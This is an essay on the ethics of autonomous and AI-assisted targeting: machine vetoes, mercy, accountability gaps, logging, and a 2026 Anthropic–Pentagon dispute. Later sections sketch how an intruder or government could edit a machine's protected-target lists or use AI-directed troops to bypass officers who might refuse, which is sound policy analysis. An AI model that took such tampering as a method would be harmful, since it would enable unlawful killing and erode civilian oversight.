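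The argument has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a smarter one might recognise civilians and spare them. Yet the objection applies only to the smarter mine, because only that mine selects its victims, and it does so without acting for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this, but they think the lives saved could outweigh the objection. They also write that if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this might well override their concern about reasons. That is a reduction of nine tenths, while the imagined machine reduces wrongful strikes by three quarters. They give no rule for deciding whether three quarters is enough, so their argument makes the machine harder to justify without ruling it out.

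### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have admitted, at least in some restricted settings. He still objects to autonomous targeting because he thinks it shows a lack of respect for the people it kills.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* uses Immanuel Kant's idea that moral agents owe one another respect as persons to explain why a human decision matters. Soldiers owe this respect even to enemies they are about to kill. A machine cannot acknowledge anyone as a person, even if death by robot is no more horrible than death by rifle. Johnson and Axinn similarly argue that a mousetrap is good enough for a mouse but not for a human being.

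A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. It adds that if sending soldiers would be permissible, but autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons would be compatible with respect. Heller gives examples of how impersonal accepted weapons already are. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't see faces. In what the United States calls signature strikes, drone crews attack groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism. Sparrow himself allows that an officer who releases an autonomous weapon might stand in a respectful relationship to the people it kills, even without knowing who they are.

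These comparisons show that anyone who accepts the argument from respect must also object to much modern warfare. Some people would willingly do so, since signature strikes have many critics. Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who sincerely believes that avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths.

Heller questions whether the victims would agree. A person under a falling bomb can't tell whether a human or a machine released it. Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people fear drones more than soldiers, but humans were flying those drones, so this is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Heller also quotes Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that being killed by a human could be worse, because the victim knows that the killer could show pity and has chosen not to.

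Taking care not to kill the wrong person is also a form of respect. If the force rejects the machine to treat enemy fighters as persons, it commits 15 more wrongful strikes for every 1,000 vans, against people who were never lawful targets. They could reasonably feel that the force had put them at greater risk to show respect for others.

### The freedom to spare

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature instead of a fascist. Michael Walzer retold the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with others about soldiers who chose not to kill an enemy they could lawfully have shot.

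The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use these stories in an argument that grants from the start that machines may follow the law better than people:

1. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
2. A soldier can therefore choose not to kill, whether from pity, principle or mere whim.
3. An autonomous weapon that attacks every target the law allows leaves no room for this choice.
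4. Replacing soldiers with such weapons would therefore remove a restraint that the law leaves to people.

Shany and Shereshevsky think a soldier's ability to refuse matters even if the soldier feels no compassion. They consider it part of human dignity that soldiers remain more than instruments of the war and that the people they target can hope to live, and the ability to refuse allows both. They also fear what would happen if a force always used all the violence the law permits against every lawful target.

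Their argument reveals a problem with the imagined machine's record. An investigator would have to count Orwell's man as a missed threat, because he was a lawful target. Suppose that five of the commander's 30 missed threats were fighters he recognised and decided to let go. If those acts of mercy are not counted as errors, he made only 25 mistakes. The machine, with 20, still does better, but its lead falls from ten to five.

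Engineers might try to program mercy, for example by having the machine spare lone fighters who are washing or asleep. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that this would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that any state plans it and point out that such mercy would still be preprogrammed. This may not matter much to the fighter, since a rule saves his life as effectively as a whim does, and would spare him even when a soldier in a cruel mood would not. But a rule covers only what somebody foresaw, and nobody would have thought to write one for a soldier holding up his trousers as he runs.

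They also accept that the machine could be justified if it reduced suffering enough. They ask for less human involvement than Heyns does, because they think it is enough that a person can intervene at some point during the attack. The machine could select the van as long as the commander could call off the strike. They think decision-support systems pass this test too. A commander who trusts the software about whether the driver is a fighter can still decide to let him live.

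They seem to ask too little here, because they explicitly require only that a person be formally able to choose, however strong the pressure to follow the machine. Orwell spared the man because he saw him. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name and a score, as the anonymous source described with Lavender, is formally free to spare the person but sees nothing that might prompt them to. To protect this freedom in practice, a force would have to show commanders the people they are about to kill and give them time to look.

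### Testing mercy

Heller thinks that compassion does too little good in war to justify keeping humans in charge. The crew of a rocket launcher 50 miles from its target has no chance to feel it. Compassion also can't prevent a strike on a family that the crew mistakes for fighters. When soldiers do see their victims, many kill them anyway. Heller cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 places where attackers were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He also cites a figure from Vietnam, where about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat.

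The Vietnam figure is weak evidence on this question, because shooting back in a firefight is very different from shooting a man who is holding up his trousers. The massacres are a more serious objection. The same freedom that allowed Orwell to spare someone allows other soldiers to commit murder, and murder may well be more common. But a force could restrict the freedom to murder and keep the freedom to spare. A machine that could only block attacks on civilians would prevent some murders without forcing anyone to kill a fighter.

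#### Soldiers facing a crowd

Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd are a harder case for Heller. In Petrograd in 1917, men of the Volynsky regiment who had shot demonstrators one day refused to do so the next. They mutinied, other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Their refusal differs from Orwell's mercy because Orwell could lawfully have shot his man, whereas IHL forbids soldiers to target a crowd of civilians.

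Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that it would be far easier to get a machine to carry out a criminal order than to get soldiers to. Heller replies that weapons could be programmed to refuse civilian targets, and that soldiers are more likely to obey criminal orders than to refuse them. The case of the Volynsky regiment partly supports both sides, because the men who refused had obeyed the day before.

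Heller's answer depends on who controls the program. A government that wants to shoot a crowd with rifles needs hundreds of soldiers to cooperate, and each of them can see the crowd. With machines, it may need only the few people who can change their settings. The imagined machine's excellent record would not protect the crowd after such a change, because the machine earned that record under the old settings. This is a good reason to keep soldiers whose consent the government needs, even if they are worse at identifying vans. A machine that could also refuse would be a second obstacle to the shooting.

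#### Mercy with a price

At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather so much that he had forgotten to stay under cover. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant was displeased, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

Heller sides with the sergeant, arguing that the German might later have murdered prisoners or Jews and that an army that often spared its enemies would lose. But nobody knows what the German did afterwards, and the mere possibility of future crimes would count against sparing almost anyone. The sergeant's own reason was better, because he feared a specific danger to comrades who had not agreed to take the risk.

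The value of mercy depends heavily on whom it puts at risk. Alex Leveringhaus, a philosopher who defends the freedom to spare an enemy, agrees that pity would be out of place towards a militia on its way to commit a massacre. If a van is carrying a bomb towards twenty soldiers at a gate, the commander has no good claim to let it pass because the driver looks young. If the driver is a fighter who has stopped far away to swim, sparing him adds little danger, particularly if someone can capture him. The argument against letting a machine overrule the commander is much stronger in the second case, but many strikes on moving vehicles are closer to the first.

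### Whether commanders would forget how to judge

Even a machine that made better decisions might make its users worse at deciding. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, develop this worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They draw on Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by making decisions and reflecting on them. Ringquist and Thompson argue that commanders who repeatedly accept a machine's answer form a habit of not deliberating. They call the result "moral deskilling" and think it can happen even when the machine's answers are right.

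They do not want commanders to avoid AI, because a commander who routinely ignored a useful tool would lack prudence, which is also a virtue. Their remedy is for officers to practise planning both with and without AI.

It is plausible that relying on AI weakens commanders' judgement. Ringquist and Thompson describe how Israel used AI to speed up targeting in Gaza, but they don't measure whether any commander's judgement has declined, and they expressly decline to say whether Israel's leaders lost moral skill. A study could have one group of officers use the software during a year of exercises while another group works without it, then compare the two groups' decisions when neither has it.

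Losing the skill of judging vans would matter even if the imagined machine did it better than a skilled commander. An enemy may jam the machine, or the war may move to a place where it has no track record. People also have to decide how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed threat, and notice when the machine begins to fail. These are reasons to train commanders, but they can't justify letting a commander practise on real vans when doing so would cause 15 additional wrongful strikes in every 1,000.

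The argument about losing skill also counts against a machine veto, unlike the arguments from dignity. Commanders who expect software to stop their mistakes get less practice at finding them. They would still have to propose each strike, so they would probably lose less skill than if the machine did everything.

### What the people in the van could claim

A human decision mostly protects the interests of people other than the family in the van. It may preserve the commander's moral skill or an enemy fighter's hope of mercy, but the family's main interest is in not being killed by mistake.

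The philosophers Simpson and Müller approach killer robots through the ethics of imposing risk, and conclude that some lethal malfunctions could be permissible. In the imagined case, everyone who drives a white van near the base runs some risk, before any strike, of being wrongfully killed, and that risk is four times as high with the commander in charge as with the machine. A force that kept the commander in charge would need a reason that these drivers could accept, and wanting to show respect to enemy fighters seems unlikely to be one. MacIntosh believes that most people would rather be in the power of a good robot that kills only those who deserve it than in the power of a bad human who also kills others.

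An enemy fighter would prefer that the commander decide, because the commander misses more targets and sometimes shows mercy. But the fighter's claim is weaker than that of the people at the gate, because the law permits the force to attack him and a missed van bomb may kill them.

The force also has more than two options. The table assumes that the commander and the machine would both make the same two wrongful strikes and miss the same ten threats, and that the machine would have attacked all five fighters whom the commander spared.

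| Arrangement | Wrongful strikes | Lawful targets not attacked | Can a person spare a fighter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander decides alone | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Machine decides alone | 5 | 20 | No |
| Machine decides, but the commander can cancel out of mercy | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Commander decides, but the machine can veto | 2 | 40 | Yes |

When the machine decides whether the people in the van are fighters and the commander can cancel the strike out of mercy, they make fewer errors of both kinds than the commander would alone. His freedom to spare people is therefore no reason to let him decide whether they are fighters. But he would have to trust the machine on that question and cancel only for mercy. Experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that he might also cancel some strikes because he wrongly doubted the machine.

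This arrangement would probably satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, but not Heyns, because a commander who only fails to cancel a strike may not have decided anything. The machine's veto does meet Heyns's demand, because a person decides on every killing and can do so for the right reasons and with respect for the enemy, while the machine can only stop the force from killing. The veto is also the safest option for the family. It leads to 20 more missed threats than if the machine decided alone, but three fewer wrongful strikes. Leaders would have to consider a wrongful strike almost seven times as bad as a missed threat to prefer the veto on those numbers alone.

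The soldiers at the gate might complain that a machine with no understanding of death had left them at risk of being killed. Heyns wrote about decisions to use force, so his argument doesn't strictly cover their case, but his idea that someone should appreciate what is at stake seems to apply. Letting the commander lift the veto after considering the machine's warning would partly answer the complaint, but some wrongful strikes would then go ahead.

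Someone might still prefer letting the commander decide alone to giving the AI a veto, because the veto leads to ten more missed threats. That objection is about accuracy, and better software might remove it. Dignity is a much weaker reason for the preference, because a human still makes every decision to kill when the AI has a veto.

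## Who answers for a mistake when the machine and the commander disagreed

If a person makes every decision to kill, someone can answer for each wrongful strike. Santoro describes this in his Modern War Institute essay as one of the traditional reasons for keeping people in the decision to fire. A machine that can warn or veto makes it less clear who was at fault, because the commander may have had a correct warning before the wrongful strike, a false one or none.

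### What a court would have to prove

Answering for a mistake can mean anything from a reprimand to a prison sentence, and a war crime conviction is the hardest outcome to obtain. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), this excludes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk of harm. The court read the article the same way in the Katanga case. Heller notes that customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness.

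A commander who sincerely believed that the white van carried fighters did not intend to attack civilians. The honest-mistake standard also requires the belief to be reasonable, but Heller points out that an honest belief prevents a conviction for a war crime even if the commander was grossly negligent in forming it. A military can still discipline the commander for negligence, and the victims' relatives can blame the commander whatever a court decides.

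### The commander ignored a correct warning

Suppose the software warns that the crew lost the van it was tracking behind a building and is now following a different one. The commander fires anyway and kills a family. If he believed the warning, he knew he was probably attacking civilians, and a prosecutor might be able to show intent. If he took it for another false alarm, he lacked that knowledge, and the question is whether he was negligent.

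Who answers for the mistake depends partly on the machine's record. In the worked example where the machine shared some of the commander's faulty data, only 26% of its alarms were right. An alarm therefore meant a 26% chance that the commander had the wrong van, which is high, though he might say the machine's record gave him good reason to ignore it. With nothing else to go on, he could be only 74% sure of his target. Leaders who consider a wrongful strike four times as bad as a missed threat would want him to be at least 80% sure before firing. If they thought the two errors equally bad, 74% would have been enough. It is hard to judge him fairly unless they told him how sure he had to be.

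A log could prove when the warning appeared and what it said, but not that the commander read it or had time to act on it. In 2018 an experimental self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) reports that the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her. An accurate log of that alert would make the driver look as though she had ignored a warning, even though it came too late for her to use.

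### The commander obeyed a false warning

Now suppose the crew had followed the right van all along. The commander believes the false warning and holds fire, and the van's bomb kills soldiers at the gate. He has not committed a war crime by holding fire, because IHL never requires an attack. His superiors could still ask whether he neglected his duty to protect the soldiers. If an analyst beside him had watched the van the whole time and he didn't ask her, he shares the blame. If he had no way to check, it is hard to see what he did wrong.

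A false warning can also cause a wrongful strike, as when the Patriot software reported incoming missiles. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers fighter pilots whose displays use AI to mark each object as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold a pilot responsible for destroying a friendly aircraft if the display was wrong. Devitt would usually say no, because she excuses people who acted on bad information unless they caused their own ignorance. Blame would then fall on whoever built or approved the software, if they could have prevented the error. For the Tornado, that would include the people who chose the Patriot's overly broad criteria.

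A log of what the display showed would protect the pilot. It might not explain the error, since even developers cannot fully account for some outputs of advanced AI, as Justice in Conflict notes. But if the log also kept the sensor data and the software version, engineers could rerun the case. If the error recurred, and ordinary testing would have revealed it, that would be evidence against the people responsible for the testing.

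### The machine stopped a strike that was needed

If the commander correctly orders a strike on the van and the machine blocks it, his best defence is the log showing his order and the block. He is at fault only if he could have lifted the block and had good reason to. The bomber is responsible for the deaths at the gate, but the soldiers' families may also ask why their own side's software stopped the strike.

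Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, suggest a way to divide the blame, although they were writing about robots that kill civilians. They compare such robots to a bridge. A public authority decides how reliable the bridge must be, which they call the tolerance level, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when the limit was five tons, the driver is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody may be to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used money better spent elsewhere.

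One failure does not always show whether a product met its standard. If a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, regulators have to look at many patients to tell whether it meets that limit. Similarly, if leaders accept that a veto will block up to 10% of valid strikes, investigators would need records of hundreds of strikes to tell whether the real figure was 10% or 20%. If it was 10%, the engineers delivered what the leaders asked for, and the leaders have to defend that figure to the families.

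These records will probably make the veto look worse than it is. Everyone sees the explosion when the veto wrongly protects a bomber, but when it rightly protects a family in a van, nobody has much reason to find out who was inside.

### The machine stayed silent

In the last case, the software gives no warning, the commander takes this as reassurance, and the strike hits a school. Something like this may have happened in Minab, where some staff reportedly relied on the Maven system to flag outdated intelligence. If nobody knew the building was a school, a war crimes conviction under Article 30 would be very unlikely. Several people could still be negligent, including those who failed to correct the record, officers who relied on a check without asking whether it existed, and anyone who led them to think it did.

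The law also treats failing to prevent an attack differently from launching one. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes conduct, such as directing an attack against civilians, while the parallel crimes in the First Additional Protocol require death or serious injury. Liability for an omission seems to be limited to crimes that require such a result, so a supervisor who did nothing may be easier to convict under the Protocol's definitions than under the Rome Statute's. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes research by Marta Bo on a related case, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks attacks a bus full of civilians and nobody stops it. A supervisor watching that weapon might see the bus, but someone using software that gives no warning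 has nothing comparable to react to.

An empty log proves very little, because the software may have checked the target and found nothing, compared it only with an old database, or never run the check. To be useful as evidence, the log has to list which checks ran, what data they used, and how old the data were.

An article in The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, proposes a record of this kind. In its example, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. According to the article, published Australian doctrine contains no standard for judging that commander. Under the proposal, an operator would read out the recommendation, the model's name and its confidence score, plus a flag if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if engineers had recently updated the model. The commander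 would acknowledge each item. The record would prove that the commander heard about the weaknesses, but it would not give him the time or the means to resolve them.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In some of these cases nobody deserves punishment. Sparrow thinks that this can make a weapon wrong to use. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs as follows:

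1. A force may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot, if they disclosed the risk or if the machine has learned to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot, if the machine really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine cannot, because it does not suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a machine in war.

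Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect for the enemy, whose relatives should be able to learn who was responsible for a death and why it happened. He accepts that every war includes accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

The argument is strongest against letting a machine attack after the commander has refused. Nobody could fairly blame him for a strike he rejected, so either the designers and senior leaders answer for it or no one does. The argument is much weaker against letting the machine only warn or veto, since a person still orders every strike.

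Simpson and Müller think the leaders would have to answer for the machine's mistake. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for an officer to control fully but too immature to blame. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, and the same applies to an incompetent machine. This argument seems right, but it covers only leaders who should have known better. If a well-tested machine fails within its tolerance level, Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame.

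### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

Heller answers objections like Sparrow's by arguing that the responsibility gap exists even without AI. A soldier who attacks an ambulance because he sincerely takes it for a tank has not committed a war crime, and neither has one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In his view, the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they leave a larger one than human soldiers do. He also thinks involving many people can make it easier to find someone responsible. If a weapon kills police because it cannot tell their uniforms from soldiers', the military officer who activated it may have known nothing of the fault, but a programmer who did know could be guilty of aiding the crime.

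Bo agrees that the gap already exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that target intentional harm, to a lack of political will and to the belief that some mistakes will always happen. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The person who estimates casualties feels pressured by the commander, the commander trusts the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence. When software is involved, they can blame that too.

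Bo wants the law to consider the errors of the whole system of people and machines. She expects prosecutors to rely more on failures of supervision and on foreseeable risks. Her earlier research suggests this may achieve little. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) covers attacks in which AI supported the targeting decision. According to Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the 2021 work concludes that most cases would fail to meet even a lower standard of intent, because working with the machine changes the conditions in which operators think. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving such systems. It is also unclear how a system can answer for a mistake. A state can pay compensation and change its procedures, as Simpson and Müller's drug company might owe money without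 being at fault, but a family may still want to know who made the decision.

Santoro's proposal is more definite. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same grades to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. An engineer who ignored a known fault or a procurement officer who skipped the checks is more to blame than a colleague who followed the protocols in good faith. This fits the case of the ignored warning well, since the commander could answer for dismissing it and the engineers for leaving so many false alarms that crews had stopped listening. But it would be difficult to hold everyone to account, because an engineer at a private company does not normally answer to a military court. Devitt notes that Nissenbaum warned in 1996 about firms that own software without accepting liability for it.

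In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that someone accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. No one would then have to search for fault, and the relatives would know who was responsible. Sparrow's worry about punishing people for things they could not control would remain, though consent makes it less serious. The arrangement would be fairer if the office-holder saw all the test results and could withdraw the machine.

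### Blaming the nearest person

In practice the blame may go to whoever was closest to the mistake. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which investigators and the public still focused on the pilot, even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. Devitt calls good soldiers in this position "cooked apples", because their own organisation has put them in conditions where they cannot make good decisions.

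The Uber crash is Devitt's main example. The car's software had repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as she crossed the road. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because frequent alerts distracted its test drivers. A year earlier it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, so nobody was there to help watch the road or keep the driver alert. The driver was on her phone. By Devitt's account, the legal case ended with the driver liable and Uber not. The driver did do something wrong, and she might have prevented the death if she had been watching the road. But researchers have known since the 1940s that people's attention drifts when they monitor something for a long time, and Uber designed a job that required the driver to stay attentive throughout.

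The Kunduz hospital strike is closer to a real disagreement, because the gunship's crew relied on a description of the building when their targeting system pointed elsewhere. In an account that Devitt quotes, the US military punished 12 of the 16 people involved, with penalties including reprimands, retraining and removal from command. One was a general, so the blame extended beyond the crew. But Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the technical and human arrangements behind the attack.

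An analyst who approves one of Lavender's names after 20 seconds could be in the driver's position. Before blaming that analyst, investigators should establish whether they had the information to disagree, the time to use it and real freedom to say no. A log can help establish the first two. For the third, Devitt proposes interviewing operators about the points at which they felt free, capable and responsible. Militaries could ask these questions during exercises and redesign the job before anyone dies. The answers will be imperfect evidence, because some operators feel more or less responsible than their control over the outcome warrants.

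### Careful or defensive commanders

A commander who knows that the log will show every ignored warning may check more thoroughly, but he may also stop using his own judgement. The log is evidence against him if he ignores an alarm and a family dies, but he can blame the machine if he calls off a strike over a false alarm and a bomb later goes off. The safest course for his career is to obey every time, which in practice gives the machine a veto that nobody decided to give it. In the worked example, this would mean giving up 90 valid strikes in every 1,000. If the machine also recommends attacks, the same fear of blame could push him to fire against his better judgement.

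Developers can be defensive too. A company that adds a warning about possible civilians to every target can always show that it warned the commander. Devitt examined Palantir's 2023 marketing for a military AI platform, in which the company promised a secure digital record of what operators and AI did. She found no clear explanation of how operators could check the data they received, and thought the material put responsibility back on the operators.

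No experiment described here has tested whether logging warnings changes decisions to strike. The closest evidence comes from the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues held accountable, and it was mixed. The effect of a log probably depends on how the military uses it. If investigators open it only after a civilian dies, commanders will learn to obey every warning. If investigators also reviewed a sample of obeyed warnings, commanders would see that obeying needlessly is a mistake too. The Cove calls for a review record for every strike that AI recommended, whatever the result.

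Commanders should also be able to record a short reason for disagreeing, such as an interpreter's report that the van belongs to the baker. Investigators could then judge the decision by what the commander knew, and engineers could learn what the software had missed. The log should cover the developers' choices too, including known faults and when anyone changed an alarm's sensitivity, because otherwise it will contain evidence mainly about the person who fired.

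### Whether blame is worth more mistakes

Some people would keep a less accurate human procedure because it leaves someone to blame. The imagined commander from earlier wrongly strikes 20 vans in every 1,000, where the machine would strike five. Many of his 20 mistakes would be honest and reasonable, so he would not be to blame for all of them. If an inquiry could fairly blame him for four, the force would have accepted 15 more wrongful strikes to hold someone responsible for four.

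Simpson and Müller argue that the machine should be judged by the risk to civilians. They compare it to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam may collapse and drown people, but the villagers have reason to want it if it makes them less likely to drown overall. Similarly, civilians could accept a machine whose rare mistakes are nobody's fault, as long as it puts them at less risk than human soldiers would and its makers have reduced that risk as far as technology allows. Victims' relatives would lose the chance to see someone punished, but they could still receive compensation and an explanation, and a good log would make that explanation better than many families get now.

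This reasoning works for mistakes but not for deliberate crimes. Sparrow warns that if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, prosecutions will fail and wars will become worse. Heller expects that if an officer changes a machine's settings to kill civilians, the change will leave a trace in the system. A prosecutor can use that trace only if the people who can change the settings cannot also delete it.

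## Who sets the machine's limits, and what states now require

Whoever can change a machine's settings also decides which strikes it will stop. If the machine blocks a strike on a white van, it may be applying a law that parliament passed, a list that headquarters compiled or a refusal that a software company trained into it. An intruder may also have hacked the system and marked the van as an ambulance. The commander might see the same message in each case, but only parliament and headquarters have the right to give him orders.

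A machine that overrules him therefore uses authority that someone else delegated to it or an intruder stole. When headquarters set the limit, the block is like a colonel's order over the radio to stop. This can strengthen civilian control, the principle that elected leaders and the officials they appoint direct the armed forces. A law normally reaches a gunship crew through ministers, generals, manuals and briefings, and any of these can fail. The crew over Kunduz had taken off without the no-strike list, so software that applied the list would have enforced a decision headquarters had already made.

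Delegation can also go wrong without an intruder. Suppose a law prohibits strikes within 200 metres of a school unless a general approves them, and cautious engineers program the machine to block all strikes within 500 metres. The van stops 300 metres from a school and the machine blocks the strike, although neither the legislature nor any general chose that limit. The commander would need to see which rule the machine was applying and who had set it to notice this. He would also need a quick way to reach someone who could lift the block.

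An enemy able to edit the list could do more damage, for example by registering a barracks as a clinic or deleting a real clinic. If the machine can only veto strikes, the enemy could leave a unit unable to defend itself but could not order an attack. A machine able to order strikes could let the enemy turn the force's own weapons on anyone within range.

### Machines that direct soldiers

Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, describes future combat as "centaur warfighting", in which people direct machines as a centaur's human head directs its horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) think future teams are more likely to resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. AI would control, supervise or command the humans.

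Sparrow and Henschke predict that teams of people directed by software would probably beat teams of robots under human control. According to Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, they reason that AI is better at the mental tasks of fighting a war than robots are at the physical ones. A program might plan an assault on a building, for example, while a robot struggles with the rubble on the stairs. A force that wanted to win would then let software plan the assault and have people carry it out.

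The prediction compares what software can do with what robots can do. It leaves open whether software is better than a lieutenant at telling a fighter from a farmer, so AI-led teams might win more battles and still commit more wrongful strikes. Winning also would not give the software a right to command anyone, because somebody with that right would have to delegate it.

Such delegation could strengthen civilian control when officers resist government policy. Suppose a government orders its army to stop shelling a city and a local commander wants to continue. If the gun crews receive their orders through an AI whose instructions ministers control, the commander's orders will not reach them.

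The same arrangement could also bypass officers who might object to an order, such as one to fire on protesters. If an AI directs every squad, a president's staff could send instructions straight to the soldiers. This would give the president more control over the army but make it harder for the legislature and courts to control the president, which is also supposed to be part of civilian control.

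The soldiers could still refuse, as the Volynsky regiment did in 1917. But the AI might tell one soldier to close a street, another to drive a truck and a third to fire at a vehicle it describes as hostile, without any of them seeing the crowd or knowing the purpose of the operation. They could refuse more easily if every instruction stated its purpose and named an officer who could cancel it. That officer would also need time to think, and an officer responsible for 500 instructions an hour has about seven seconds for each.

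### A government that changes the limits

If leaders remove hospitals from the protected list, or raise the number of civilian deaths they will accept, the same software will allow strikes that it used to block. They could also have software that spares buildings marked with a red cross attack them instead, and engineers would only have to change what the program does after it detects the cross. A government could also have the machine overrule commanders who refuse to fire.

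One safeguard is to require two institutions, such as the defence ministry and an inspector who answers to the legislature, to agree before anyone changes the limits. This would be more reliable against a rogue general than against a government that controls both institutions. It would also slow justified changes. If fighters occupy a hospital listed as off-limits to attack and fire from its windows, soldiers outside may need someone to lift the block within minutes.

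The two kinds of change could have different rules. One senior officer might be allowed to lift the block for a particular building for a day, but have to record the reason, while removing hospitals as a category would require a vote in the legislature. A government with a loyal majority could still win that vote, but the vote would be public.

### What Anthropic refused and the Pentagon demanded

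A private supplier could also restrain a government that wanted fewer limits. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a supplier may do this.

Both sides accept much of the history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms of use allowed more than the commercial ones, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks on a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

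The company's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might become critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about error, so better software and testing could answer it. His objection to mass surveillance was about democratic values, and he held it even where current law permits the surveillance.

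The department's demand applied to every supplier. In a memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

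The negotiations failed. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), Anthropic said the department's latest wording made "virtually no progress" on either limit. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

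The department has since described the restrictions as broader. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court's account lists only the two limits, so Michael may have meant earlier terms or read those two very broadly.

### How the dispute stands

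Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that one designation broke the law it relied on. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

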